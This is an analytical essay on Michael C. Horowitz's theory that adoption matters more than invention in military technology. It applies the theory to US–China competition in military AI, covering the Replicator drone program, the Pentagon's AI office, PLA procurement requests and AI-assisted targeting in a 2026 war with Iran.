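# Michael C. Horowitz on US–China Competition in Military AI

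## Horowitz's theory of how new technology becomes military power

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. He directs Perry World House, the university's global affairs center, and is senior fellow for technology and innovation at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. *Dr. Michael C. Horowitz* (2026), a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists both posts. He joined the Pentagon in 2022 as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities in July 2023, and left in August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*, he played a major role in revising Directive 3000.09,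 the department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions. He is also a senior advisor at a consultancy (WestExec, *Michael Horowitz*) and a member of an international commission on responsible military AI (Doha Forum, *Prof. Michael C. Horowitz*).

Horowitz holds that the contest between the United States and China in military AI (AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from paperwork to weapons) will depend more on adoption than on invention. Adoption means putting a technology into regular use at scale, with the necessary budgets, training and procedures, so a prototype or a successful trial does not count. His emphasis on adoption goes back to his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which won three scholarly prizes and examines battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

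### Money and organizational change

The book sets out Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the money and organizational change an innovation requires determine who adopts it and who gains from it. He defines a major military innovation as a large change in how leading armed forces fight that lets them turn what they own into power more efficiently. New hardware is often part of that change but is seldom enough on its own. At the "demonstration point," a first user shows the world what the innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Every other state then has to respond by copying the innovation, looking for a counter, balancing against the first user, siding with that user, or staying neutral.

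Financial intensity is the cost of adopting an innovation, and it depends mostly on the price of each unit. According to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz treats an innovation with civilian uses as cheaper to adopt than a purely military one. This matters a good deal for AI, which has civilian uses.

Organizational capital is a military's ability to change its structure, training and habits to use something new. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets." It cannot be measured directly, so he uses three proxies. The first is how broadly a military defines its main job, which he judges from internal documents. The US Marine Corps defines its job broadly, so it should find change easier than the US Army. The second is how much the military spends on experiments, which he takes from budgets. The third is its age, counted from the last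 change of regime or the last defeat in a major war, because he reasons that older organizations grow rigid.

Higher demands of either kind slow the spread of an innovation and make any given state less likely to try it. Whether a state that tries also succeeds depends on whether its own money and flexibility exceed what the innovation requires. Expensive innovations favor the powers already on top, because few others can pay, while cheap ones threaten them. Where an innovation demands deep reorganization, the first user keeps its lead longer, since a rival can buy the equipment more easily than the habits. Crossing the two variables gives four combinations:

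| What the innovation demands | Who adopts | How fast it spreads | First user's lead | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much money, much reorganization | The few states with both wealth and flexibility | Very slowly | Long | Carrier warfare |
| Much money, little reorganization | Mostly rich states | Slowly, then faster as costs fall | Shorter, until another state can pay | Nuclear weapons |
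| Little money, much reorganization | Flexible organizations, often young ones | Unevenly | Long over rivals that cannot reorganize | Suicide bombing |
| Little money, little reorganization | Almost anyone | Fast | Short | None |

Battleships fall in the middle on both counts.

Nuclear weapons and suicide bombing show why Horowitz needs both variables, financial cost and organizational change. A nuclear program is very expensive, but even a crude bomb brings enormous power with little reorganization. Nuclear weapons therefore widened the gap between the major powers and the rest, a conclusion quoted in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, another review of his book, in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group that adopts it has to change whom it recruits and how it trains them. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz notes that the Provisional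 IRA and the Basque group ETA never made the change and that the Palestine Liberation Organization held off until the intifada of the 2000s. Al-Qaeda had no operating routine to protect, and it sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

### The aircraft carrier

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best battleship navy in the world and wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, able to strike on its own. That idea transformed naval warfare. In Horowitz's view, the Royal Navy fell behind because it didn't recognize this use for the carrier.

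Carrier warfare was hard to copy even after other navies knew how it worked. A navy has to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating the carrier with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018, Horowitz judged that China was only starting to become competent after two decades of trying. Cost also led many naval powers to drop out of the competition or align with the United States. He found that most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers, to carriers of their own.

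How well the carrier case fits Horowitz's theory depends on how strictly one defines success. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that he seems to count only something like a full American carrier group, which excludes France and its smaller *Charles de Gaulle*. If success were a matter of degree, France would come close. The slow spread of carriers would still need explaining, but the United States would no longer look like the only country to have succeeded.

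### Bringing the theory to AI

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. He wrote it alone while he was a professor, four years before he joined the Biden administration.

Horowitz regards AI as an enabler, "a general-purpose technology with a multitude of applications." This makes it closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a submarine, which has a fairly narrow job. AI can steer vehicles and drones without human supervision, help commanders manage a battle, and sift information. Project Maven, for example, is a US program to analyze drone video automatically, and it relies on the same basic task as software that tags vacation photos. Unlike a stealth bomber, AI has to be built into something else before a country can use it.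 Most of its military effect depends on how the country does this and how it changes the way people work around the technology.

AI was not yet a military innovation by the book's definitions. As Horowitz said, no armed force in 2018 had changed how it fought by using AI. He therefore had no demonstration point and no settled practice whose demands he could assess, so he adapted the theory by asking where the important advances would come from.

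In Horowitz's theory, AI will spread quickly if commercial firms drive its advances and militaries can use algorithms similar to civilian ones. Firms carry the technology across borders, competitors copy it, and many developers release their work openly, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015, so first movers struggle to keep a lead. Horowitz thinks the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity, in which many countries competed at once, is a better comparison than the space race between two governments. If everyone's systems are about equally good, states may compete on quantity instead. The great powers will differ mainly in how well they design forces, training and plans around tools they all have. His extreme example is France in 1940, where both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a new way of using them together.

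The most important military uses of AI may have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial equivalent, and even image recognition needs protection against hacking and deliberate deception before a military can rely on it in the field. In that case, rivals would have to steal such systems or work out how to imitate them. First movers would keep their lead, and the competition would narrow to a few leading militaries, among which Horowitz named the United States, China and Russia.

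The price of computing could affect how widely AI spreads. A trained algorithm is software, so it is easy to copy, and running it takes much less computing power than training it, which requires expensive hardware. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more countries with technology companies of their own will catch up. If it stays too expensive for firms in most countries, AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the innovators' advantage will last. Horowitz did not say in 2018 which outcome he expected.

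Horowitz was firmer about organizations. Maven was easy to absorb because it threatened nobody's standing. Software took over some of the work of watching video without otherwise changing how the services worked. In the theory's terms, Maven was close to the combination of low cost and little organizational change, for which the book has no case. Swarms of cheap drones are harder to adopt because they challenge a long-standing preference for small numbers of excellent aircraft. Fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force, would also have to accept a change in what earns status and promotion. A military can quickly adopt uses of AI that require little organizational change and still miss the ones that would shift the balance of power.

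The article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Horowitz thought these systems were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. General-purpose language models arrived well within that period, so applying his 2018 scenarios to them stretches the original argument. He also commented on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Developing AGI first would settle the competition only if the winner could lock in its lead before others followed, which he thought unlikely.

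### The United States and China in 2018

In 2018, Horowitz thought the United States and China seemed furthest ahead in developing AI. The year before, China had published a national strategy with the stated aim of building a first-mover advantage. He wrote that China was spending much more than the United States on AI research and that its researchers were producing more papers on subjects such as deep learning. He could not tell how the money and papers would translate into working technology, so he did not conclude that China was winning.

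Horowitz called the American approach a "mixed bag." Several Pentagon agencies were connecting research to the forces, and units were experimenting on their own, but spending lagged behind official rhetoric. The Navy had chosen to buy the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft, rather than pursue an armed, stealthier drone descended from the X-47B, a demonstrator that had taken off from carriers and landed on them autonomously. He wrote that if the US military fell behind in later decades, that decision might look like an early warning.

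Horowitz feared that the United States would repeat the Royal Navy's mistake with aircraft carriers, and he has raised this concern again since leaving the Pentagon. Leading militaries have the most to unlearn, and they often believe they are ahead until their failure of imagination harms them. If China's military developed battle-management algorithms sooner, or was more willing to use them, it might shift power in the Asia-Pacific, provided that the algorithms worked as designed. Horowitz presented this as a risk and did not estimate its probability.

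### Can anyone measure capacity in advance?

Critics are most skeptical of the theory's concept of organizational capital. The Yale Review of International Studies complains that Horowitz never properly defines it, which invites circular reasoning. An analyst can infer that a state had the capacity to adopt a technology from the fact that it did, then use that capacity to explain the adoption. Horowitz came close to conceding this point in the 2018 article, where he acknowledged a "risk of tautology" in arguments from military culture, which he considered broadly consistent with his own theory. The risk arises because it can be hard to know whether an organization can adopt something until it has tried. He pointed to research on the Ottoman Empire as a sign that scholars could develop measures of openness.

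The charge that the book's argument is circular seems too strong, because an analyst can look up documents, budgets and the date of the last defeat before any innovation appears. Whether these measure flexibility is a harder question. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli raised it about the suicide-bombing case, first in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and then in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz had found, across 233 terrorist groups, that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic. But he had counted every group's age back from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year was scored as 23 years old. He was really measuring when a group formed. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may already have had suicide bombing in mind.

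The Gillis also accuse Horowitz of confusing a group's capacity to adopt the tactic with its will to do so. He assumed that every group had reason to want the tactic, so he counted each group that did not adopt it as unable to. When the Gillis added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

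Horowitz replied that his critics had misunderstood him. He said the theory predicts a divide between groups founded before suicide bombing's debut in the early 1980s and groups founded after it, so the founding date is the right thing to count. He added that armored vehicles have little to do with attacks on fixed targets such as police stations, which is a fair point. His defense of founding dates is weaker, because a group's founding date reflects the examples around it as much as its own rigidity. On will and capacity more generally, the book argues that motives may predict which states try to adopt an innovation but cannot predict which succeed, and that capacity is necessary but not the whole explanation. Colombia's FARC guerrillas reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed, which is a small piece of evidence for his view.

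Gilli and Gilli's criticism undermined one statistical test but left much of Horowitz's theory intact. They accept that organizational obstacles matter for military innovation in general, and they drew on his work in arguing that such obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare.

The theory is hard to apply in practice to the United States and China. Horowitz uses the organizational capital of an innovation's first user to estimate how much reorganization the innovation demands, and in 2018 military AI had no first user in his sense. He measures a military's age from its country's last regime change or defeat in a major war. China last changed regime in 1949, so if Vietnam counts as such a defeat, the US military is the younger and supposedly more flexible organization, which conflicts with his warning about complacent leaders. His other two proxies, spending on experiments and how broadly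 a force defines its job, look more useful, but they require close knowledge of both militaries.

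## Why he thinks adoption matters more than invention

In a February 2025 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Horowitz said his biggest worry about military AI was that American companies might lead the world in AI breakthroughs while the US government lagged in using them. China might make those breakthroughs later but adopt them faster. Horowitz had left the Pentagon six months earlier, and he has since made much the same argument with two former colleagues there, Radha Iyengar Plumb and Lauren Kahn.

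The host, Jordan Schneider, asked what test result would convince Horowitz that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz rejected the question because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single device. It has direct military uses, and it also enriches the economy that pays for the armed forces. He said it isn't yet clear whether military benefits increase in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is. If they don't, a country could have the best model and get little military benefit from it.

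Horowitz thinks people wrongly treat technical breakthroughs and government adoption as the same event. His favorite example, apart from the aircraft carrier, is Prussia's defeat of France in 1870. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from late 2025, he said the Prussians relied on the railroad, the rifle and the telegraph. They had invented none of these, but they had worked out how to fight with them.

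The American obstacles he describes are mostly routine problems of budgeting and approval. Even in a good year, a military service waits about two years between deciding that it wants a technology and receiving the money for it. When Congress fails to pass a budget, the Pentagon can't start new programs. Horowitz complained to ChinaTalk that fourteen people can stop a new capability but no single person can approve it.

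He was much vaguer about China, and this was the least supported step in the argument he gave there. He said that "maybe" China's system would let it adopt technology faster, but he offered no measure of how fast the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does so.

Horowitz and Plumb, a former Pentagon chief digital and AI officer, put the point more strongly in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They adapted an old military saying about logistics to say that amateurs talk about model parameters and professionals talk about adoption. In Horowitz's summary, having the best models in the world won't matter if the American military and intelligence agencies lag in using them.

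### The case for a decisive lead

Several people who run AI companies think the best models could matter a great deal, even if the government is slow to adopt them. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead, even a temporary one, and turn it into lasting military superiority. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and points out that the companies promoting the idea of a race benefit from it. Their self-interest is a reason to be cautious about them, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

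The argument depends on AI improving itself. An AI system that could do AI research would help build its successor, which would do the research better, so a small lead could grow until nobody could close it. The leader might then find ways to keep others from making the same breakthroughs. Slow institutions would matter less, because a small staff with access to the system might design weapons, write the software that connects them and break into an adversary's networks without waiting for the rest of the military to reorganize. AI could also take over some of the work of adoption, such as contracts and software integration.

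Horowitz and Kahn answered this case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. They noted that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so a race toward it has no agreed finish line. They also expected AI to develop as earlier general-purpose technologies had. Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production. No single inventor or country came to dominate electricity either. Horowitz and Kahn therefore called the competition a marathon, and they wanted Washington to spend on training officials, modernizing data systems and buying AI that already works. They still wanted Washington to think about AGI, and noted that many of the same investments would hasten more advanced systems.

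Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre take a middle position in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They count at least five AI races with China, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into national security organizations. On this view, being first to the frontier is necessary for some purposes but insufficient for others. This seems easier to defend than the claim that the best models won't matter, and it preserves most of Horowitz's argument about the Pentagon.

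### Would China attack to stop American AGI?

If AGI really would settle the contest, a country about to lose might attack before its rival got there. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a Chinese strike of this kind presumes three things:

1. AGI is a finish line. A country either has it or doesn't, and getting it brings a sudden jump in capability.
2. Second place is worthless, because the jump immediately negates everything that other countries have.
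3. Progress is visible enough from outside for the attacker to know what to hit and when.

He doubts all three. People may still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI has arrived, since they tend to stop calling something AI once it works. A country that finishes second may be able to copy the leader quickly. An attacker would need timely intelligence about private research and a target whose destruction would halt that research, but the United States has many data centers.

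Chinese leaders would also have to be almost certain that AGI would cancel China's nuclear deterrent before they attacked. An attack would start a war with a nuclear power that could retaliate, so even a small doubt favors waiting and trying to catch up. Horowitz added that starting a war with no crisis under way would be close to unprecedented. He does expect more espionage and perhaps sabotage as AI advances, and he said his views could change. He was also a series editor for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organization RAND, so he evidently considers the subject worth studying.

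The reasoning about a strike is sound, but Amodei's claim is broader. A decisive lead requires only the first two of the three assumptions needed for a strike, and it could come about in complete secrecy.

### AI progress in 2026

Horowitz and Kahn had supported their skepticism by listing weaknesses that language models still had in 2025, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In January 2026, Horowitz still called superintelligence unlikely in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, while Chris McGuire, another CFR fellow, predicted in the same collection that the year might bring an "AI takeoff." McGuire's view has held up better. "Shallow reasoning" no longer describes the best models, and some of them have direct military value. By August, senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA)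 were arguing that without Anthropic's Mythos model they would find it far harder to detect and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

Other evidence from 2026 supports Horowitz's point about second place. War on the Rocks describes how young Chinese firms used distillation, training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, and offered near-frontier models at almost 90 percent off. Nobody knows how much of China's progress came from distillation, but the leaders plainly have trouble keeping competitors from learning what they know.

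Still, a short lag can mean a large gap in capability. McGuire put the American lead at seven months. He also reported that in two years Claude models had gone from two-minute software tasks to tasks that take experts nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. At that pace, roughly a 150-fold increase in two years, a rival seven months behind would manage tasks about a quarter as long. This estimate is crude because it rests on two data points, but a lead of that size would be useful in a crisis.

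Whether a military can exploit such a lead depends on how long adoption takes. If the Pentagon needs two years to fund a new technology, a seven-month lead ends before the money arrives, and Horowitz is right. But the NSA needed no new factory or weapon to use Mythos, and its staff already knew how to look for software flaws. So in cyber operations, the company leaders' case is much stronger than it was when Horowitz first answered it.

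The argument that adoption matters more than invention is weaker for weapons. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that language models had no clear operational value inside autonomous weapons, which need narrow software that runs on the weapon itself. Politics can also cut a military off from a model it already has. In July, during a feud between Anthropic and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, the contractors heard they could ignore the order for now.

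### Precise mass and the Replicator program

Horowitz's best evidence that ordinary technology can change warfare is what he calls precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate and often partly autonomous weapons and sensors. Precision guidance is about fifty years old and has spread widely. Combined with commercial manufacturing and modest AI, it lets almost any country, and some militant groups, strike accurately. In the Red Sea, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships, and the US Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million, 40 to 100 times as much.

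When Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, joined Horowitz on ChinaTalk, he said that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and elite ones up to 75 percent. AI software that steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is worst, raises the rate above 80 percent after about half an hour of training, and it doesn't require a frontier model. With it, an average pilot needs little more than one drone per hit instead of five to seven.

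Horowitz favors a "high-low mix," in which a military keeps a few expensive submarines and bombers alongside very large numbers of cheap systems that it can accept losing. This means accepting more failures among the cheap systems, which the American system for buying weapons tries hard to avoid.

Replicator was the Biden administration's attempt at rapid adoption. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. Horowitz helped drive the program and has said that this biases him. Hicks put the cost at $1 billion over two years. By Horowitz's count, moving about 0.05 percent of the defense budget to pay for it took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

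Replicator missed its target, though the exact numbers are secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, the program's former director, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in mid-2025, with thousands more on contract. He nonetheless told an interviewer "mission accomplished," the phrase in the headline of Maher's report for Inside Defense (2025). The Congressional Research Service also gave the figure as hundreds, but it relied on one former official, who may have been Allen. Responsible Statecraft contrasts the shortfall with Hegseth's claim to Congress in June that Replicator had made "enormous strides."

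The fullest independent account comes from The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on Replicator. Some blamed the program's problems on the buying process, as Horowitz does. Others blamed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in charge, for choosing new companies whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a very low priority, and an industry source said some of the services disliked the unit. The Pentagon later confirmed to the paper that it had moved the whole program to a new group under Special Operations Command.

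The 40 briefings explain only part of the delay. After Congress released the money, the program ran into unfinished products and reluctant military services. Horowitz's theory would predict the services' reluctance, but in his favorite anecdote the delay comes from outside the Pentagon. He has since acknowledged criticism of both the technology and the funding, and he says he had argued for ten times as much money. Still, Replicator delivered hundreds of drones and ordered thousands within two years, which is fast for a department that often waits that long for funds.

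### The Pentagon's AI office

The second case is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2021 to turn stalled prototypes into tools that people use. In August 2025 the department moved it from the top level of leadership into the research and engineering office. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called this a demotion. They feared that the military would take it as a sign that AI was still a research project. They also feared that CDAO's work would now have to go through the ordinary budget process.

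Their main evidence of what the office could do was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program that combines data from many sources for military headquarters. CDAO had software developers work directly with the people who would use the system. According to Plumb and Horowitz, the program reached a first usable version, or "minimum viable capability," in eighteen months and spread around the world six months later. These claims come from a former head of the office and a former colleague. A minimum viable capability is also a low bar, since it shows that the software worked well enough to use but not how many commanders came to depend on it.

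Pentagon officials said the reorganization would help create a uniform "AI-first push" and add no new layers of review. Later events don't settle whether it did. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), a new Pentagon strategy in January 2026 treated the spread of AI through the force as the decisive factor, a view close to Horowitz's own. The same month, he wrote that the department was still mostly experimenting, with "more flash than bang." Within months, US Central Command was using Claude in the war with Iran, as Kane and Chaudhry note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The reorganization evidently didn't prevent that, though it may have slowed less urgent uses.

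### Speed and responsibility

Plumb and Horowitz blame part of the delay on a "false dichotomy" between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly. They say people who hold back military AI out of caution misunderstand the safeguards the Pentagon already has, such as human oversight and rules on who is accountable. In their view, these safeguards let the Pentagon move fast. Commanders won't rely on a tool they don't trust, and testing builds that trust. For the same reason, Horowitz welcomed new money from Congress for testing and evaluation.

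Jake Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, reached a similar conclusion in GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*. The study focuses on autonomous drones and draws on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 version, he treats testing and oversight as barriers that the Pentagon should modernize but keep. He warns that gutting them could discourage adoption as well as endanger soldiers.

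Critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt technology at "breakneck speed," and that without oversight military AI could endanger lives and civil liberties. In *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) expect the harm to people to be staggering.

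Plumb and Horowitz are persuasive about failures that hurt the user. A drone that crashes or a program that fabricates intelligence will soon lose its users' trust, so careful testing does speed adoption. But the harms that worry Ayoub can fall on people outside the military. A surveillance tool may work as its operators wish and still violate someone's rights, and the operators' trust in it gives them no reason to stop. Rules that prevent this sometimes slow adoption, and they depend on who is in office. In August 2025, Plumb and Horowitz wrote that the Trump administration had embraced the Pentagon's safeguards. Five months later, the administration's new AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfection, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

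## Whether the United States or China is ahead

Horowitz thinks the United States has the better AI models, but he is less sure who leads in adoption, which he considers more important. In his April 2026 contribution to McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a set of three separate assessments, he wrote that the country that deploys AI fastest across its economy and government will shape the era, and added, "The United States is still ahead." But he has also told NPR that American AI may be better overall while Chinese AI may be better integrated into government and the economy, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *AI race well underway between US and China*.

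Both remarks concern whole countries. He has graded only the American military. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast series *Are We Ready?*, he gave the Pentagon "maybe like a C+ to B-" for how quickly it adopts new technology. He also called China the most severe military challenge the United States has faced in his lifetime, because it is pursuing every kind of capability at once and can manufacture what it designs. He still thought the United States was far ahead in undersea warfare.

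### Models and chips

Horowitz made his April judgment in response to V4, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wrote that V4 trailed the best American models but that this was "the wrong question." V4 is open, so anyone can download and modify it, and he estimated that it costs at most a quarter as much as its American competitors. An organization that wants AI in every office may care more about these advantages than about a few months of progress. He also pointed out that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Downloads are weak evidence of adoption, since people often download software they never use, and they don't show whether armies are using the models.

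Chris McGuire, assessing the same model alongside Horowitz, was less impressed by the price. DeepSeek had admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers, and McGuire argued that a low price is irrelevant if few people can buy the service. This is a good objection about DeepSeek's own service, but anyone with enough chips, including the PLA, can run an open model.

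Estimates of the American lead in models are similar. DeepSeek put it at three to six months, and McGuire and Jessica Brandt put it at about seven. By August, American experts put it at six months or less, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. These figures are too rough to show a trend, and they cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it doesn't release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

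The American lead in chips is much longer. The same experts thought China was probably years behind in making the advanced semiconductors that AI requires. Sources disagree about how far DeepSeek has escaped this problem. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on processors from the Chinese company Huawei. US officials say it used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Horowitz considers likely. McGuire noticed that DeepSeek didn't name the training chips in its technical paper, although it had done so in its paper on the previous version. Both accounts could be partly true if DeepSeek used both kinds of chip.

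In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares American worries about China to the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. He thinks people who say China would win if American development slowed are misreading China's capabilities. His case is strong on chips, but military use is harder to judge.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

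The most detailed public evidence about the PLA comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, inviting Chinese companies to bid for AI-related work. They selected these from a larger set of documents using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. This first report covers command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, but mostly leaves out robotics and autonomous vehicles.

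The PLA requested a wide variety of technology, including software to predict political unrest from news and social media, sensors to find ships and submarines, and tools to interfere with satellite signals. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Another mentioned an encryption standard that Japan's government used until 2013, which the researchers think may point to an interest in reading old intercepted messages. Many of the requests target areas where the US military is strong, especially at sea and in space.

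Many PLA contracts gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. Comparing this with the two years that Horowitz says an American service waits for money makes China look faster than it should, because the Chinese contracts were mostly small and probably experimental, while Horowitz was describing the ordinary budget process. The PLA also created obstacles for itself by excluding companies less than three years old from many requests, although it did seek models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

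Probasco and colleagues conclude that Beijing is backing its rhetoric about military AI with concrete steps. They also warn that American companies' lead in AI doesn't mean the US military will outdo the PLA in deploying it. Horowitz has a very similar worry.

Still, a request for proposals shows only that some office wanted a product and expected to pay for it. The researchers don't know whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them, and they say measuring adoption was beyond their scope. Their collection contains no classified purchases and no major weapons. It probably overrepresents work for newcomers, because the PLA seems to publish such requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, since the requests are no longer online and the report doesn't cite them individually. In Horowitz's terms, the requests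 are good evidence of experimentation, one of his three proxies for organizational capital, but very little evidence of adoption.

### Doubts among Chinese experts

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), an earlier CSET study, gives a less confident picture of the PLA. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry authors wrote 16. Many of the authors thought the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building high-end sensors, keeping communications working in a major war, and testing systems properly.

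These articles are an imperfect guide to the PLA as well. Some authors had no access to secret programs, and those who did may not have been free to describe them. Censorship and fear for their careers would tend to make authors hide problems. On the other hand, Bresnick counted an author's recommendation that China develop a technology as evidence that China was weak in it. This could exaggerate China's weaknesses, because engineers everywhere recommend more work in their own field. Bresnick also left out the articles' discussion of personnel and operational concepts, which would best test Horowitz's theory.

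The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The PLA's requests in 2023 and 2024 included many for data fusion and better sensors, two areas where Chinese experts had described weaknesses. The PLA evidently knows about these problems and is spending money on them, but neither study can establish whether it has solved them.

Buying better software may not fix a lack of trust inside the organization. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Horowitz argued more broadly in the podcast that autocracies have more incentive to use AI to cut people out because they don't trust their people, whereas the US military talks about helping soldiers perform better.

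Leaders' distrust of their officers could both speed up and hinder adoption. Such leaders have a reason to buy decision aids quickly and order everyone to use them. But an officer whose superiors trust the software more than they trust him has little reason to report its errors, and a military learns to use a new tool partly from such reports. Horowitz's account of autocracies also needs some qualification in China's case. Many of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample had misgivings about unreliable AI and worried about escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on their own side, though the PLA may still override them.

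### American AI in the Iran war

The evidence about the United States is different because it has used AI in a large war. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command ran Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which grew out of Project Maven. Kane and Chaudhry report that the system produced and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign opened at more than double the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

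*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to separate the contributions of old and new AI. According to the official, image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

The military carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Strikes and targets aren't quite the same unit, but a system that can process 5,000 targets a day probably didn't limit the campaign. Once AI speeds up one step, the limit can become the supply of weapons, the number of aircraft or the time people need to check each target. In their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn stress that Maven is not a weapon. It recommends targets, and people decide which to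 pass to the forces that will attack them.

Whether those people have enough time to decide well is a serious question. Steckler notes that the military is investigating a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers, though he doesn't say that AI chose the target.

The war is the closest thing yet to what Horowitz calls a "demonstration point" for AI. But Steckler thinks the faster targeting did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. That fits Horowitz's 2018 view of Maven, since a headquarters that already picks targets can pick them faster without reorganizing. On this evidence, the United States leads in demonstrated use of AI for targeting, but the PLA has fought no comparable war that could show its abilities.

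### The Pentagon's push for speed

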